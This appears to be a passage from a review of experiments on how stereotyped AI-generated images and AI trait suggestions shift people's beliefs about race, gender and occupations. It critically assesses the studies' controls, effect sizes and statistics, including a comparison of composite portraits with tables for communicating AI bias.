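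*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a stronger control. Participants looked at either 100 pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1 or 100 abstract fractal images of the same size. The pictures of managers also kept the model's mix of people, 85% of whom were White men.

Participants in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments gave their estimates immediately after seeing six faces. The researchers expect the effect to grow as AI images become more common, which is possible, but their experiments cannot test this. Repeated exposure could strengthen a belief, or people could forget the pictures and return to their earlier estimates. Asking the same participants again a week later would at least show whether the change lasts.

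### The AI label

Estimates did not differ significantly between people who thought AI had made the pictures and people who thought an artist had. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the effect is "entirely driven by the image's content", but a small difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

Both labels presented the pictures as invented, so a sceptical viewer had reason to discount either set. Adding a third group who believed the pictures were photographs of real American chefs would better test whether an AI label protects people. The result is still useful for policy because it doesn't support the idea that labelling a stereotyped picture is enough to cancel its influence.

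Awareness also seems to have a limited effect on what people choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer biased choices when the AI content on offer was less stereotyped, but awareness alone did not stop them from choosing content with harmless stereotypes. The study also examined 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, so it does not test SDXL directly. It points to a second way stereotypes could spread, because other people see the pictures that one person selects for a website or presentation.

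Text suggestions from AI can have a similar effect. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), participants first chose character traits to describe unfamiliar men and women based on their faces. They then did the same for new faces, with two traits highlighted as recommendations from a simulated AI system. Stereotyped recommendations made their choices more stereotyped than before. The study measured each person's starting point, which is an advantage over AlDahoul and colleagues' comparison of different groups of people.

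### Magazine covers and film posters

The closest comparison comes from some of the same researchers at the same university. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,800 Americans, using real magazine covers and film posters instead of AI images. Participants saw either eight pictures, with unrelated questions in between, or no pictures. Each condition had 200 people.

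In the first experiment, participants rated how well words such as "beautiful" and "classy" described each racial group. Racially diverse *Vogue* covers raised the average rating of Asian people by 8.9 points, of White people by 8.2 (from 55.7 to 63.9) and of Latinx people by 5.1. The rise for Black people (2.6 points) was not significant. The gap between White and Asian people shrank by less than a point, and the gap between White and Latinx people grew by about 3 points. The researchers see the higher ratings of Asian and Latinx people as evidence that inclusive pictures reduce bias, but the covers hardly reduced bias if it means rating White people above other groups.

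In the second experiment, participants estimated how many leadership positions each group holds. All-White film posters raised the estimate for White people by 6 points, while diverse posters did not change it significantly. The pattern was reversed for chefs, dietitians and journalists, where only the diverse pictures had a clear effect. Because the two experiments used different pictures and questions, it is unclear which kind of picture influences beliefs about race more.

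Diverse posters raised participants' estimates of the shares of leaders who are Black and Latinx by about 4 points each, but this may not have made the estimates more accurate. Averaged over all conditions, participants estimated that 62% of leaders were White, 26% Asian and 25% Black. These three figures alone add up to more than 100%. Black people make up 12.9% of American workers outside farming. Unless their share of leadership positions is far higher, participants were already overestimating it, and the diverse posters increased the error.

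In the third experiment, on women in film, posters of actresses in revealing clothes increased agreement that women in media "are cast for their looks" by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Posters of actresses in other clothes made no significant difference.

### Showing people the bias itself

A viewer who sees the results for many prompts side by side may notice the stereotypes instead of absorbing them. Ding and colleagues studied this with GLEaN's composite portraits. They showed 291 American adults either the 40 portraits or a table listing the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Participants then rated the imbalance in five broad groups of roles, which the researchers had not mentioned while the material was on screen.

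Both formats conveyed much the same patterns. Both groups of participants noticed that people in criminal and vulnerable roles had darker skin and people in white-collar roles had lighter skin. They also noticed gender imbalances in four of the five groups of roles. Those who saw the portraits reported a male bias in the vulnerable roles as well. Participants spent an average of 56 seconds looking at the portraits and 83 seconds looking at the table.

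The researchers asked about attitudes to AI before and after. Answers ranged from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Belief | Before, everyone | After, everyone | Change, portraits | Change, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outputs can be trusted | 3.64 | 3.13 | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| AI treats groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| AI has a positive impact | 3.48 | 3.30 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
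| Developers build AI responsibly | 3.25 | 3.14 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

Trust and belief in equal treatment fell significantly in both groups. No group saw neutral material, so some of the fall could come from answering slightly reworded questions a few minutes later. Rewording probably does not explain all of the fall in belief that AI treats groups equally, because that fall was the largest and that belief is the most closely related to the subject of the pictures.

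Ding and colleagues conclude that portraits communicate bias as effectively as a table. None of the differences between the formats in attitudes or understanding reached their strict threshold (p < 0.01), but this does not show that the formats are equally good. The table produced a larger fall in all four rows above. For trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from practically no difference to an extra fall of 0.37 points with the table. People also rated the table slightly higher for clarity and for informing the public. The portraits save time but may have a slightly weaker effect.

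Republicans were an exception, as those who saw the portraits rated the patterns a more serious concern (3.90 out of 5) than those who saw the table did (3.02). This was one of two significant subgroup differences in 114 tests. Chance alone would produce about one at that significance threshold, so the result needs replication before anyone uses it to choose a format for a political audience.

Ding and colleagues warn that composite portraits could reinforce stereotypes if people see them without an explanation. Their survey cannot test this because its questions were about AI and the patterns in its output, not about real doctors or security guards. Researchers could test it by showing the portraits with and without an explanation, then asking viewers to estimate who does each job in real life.
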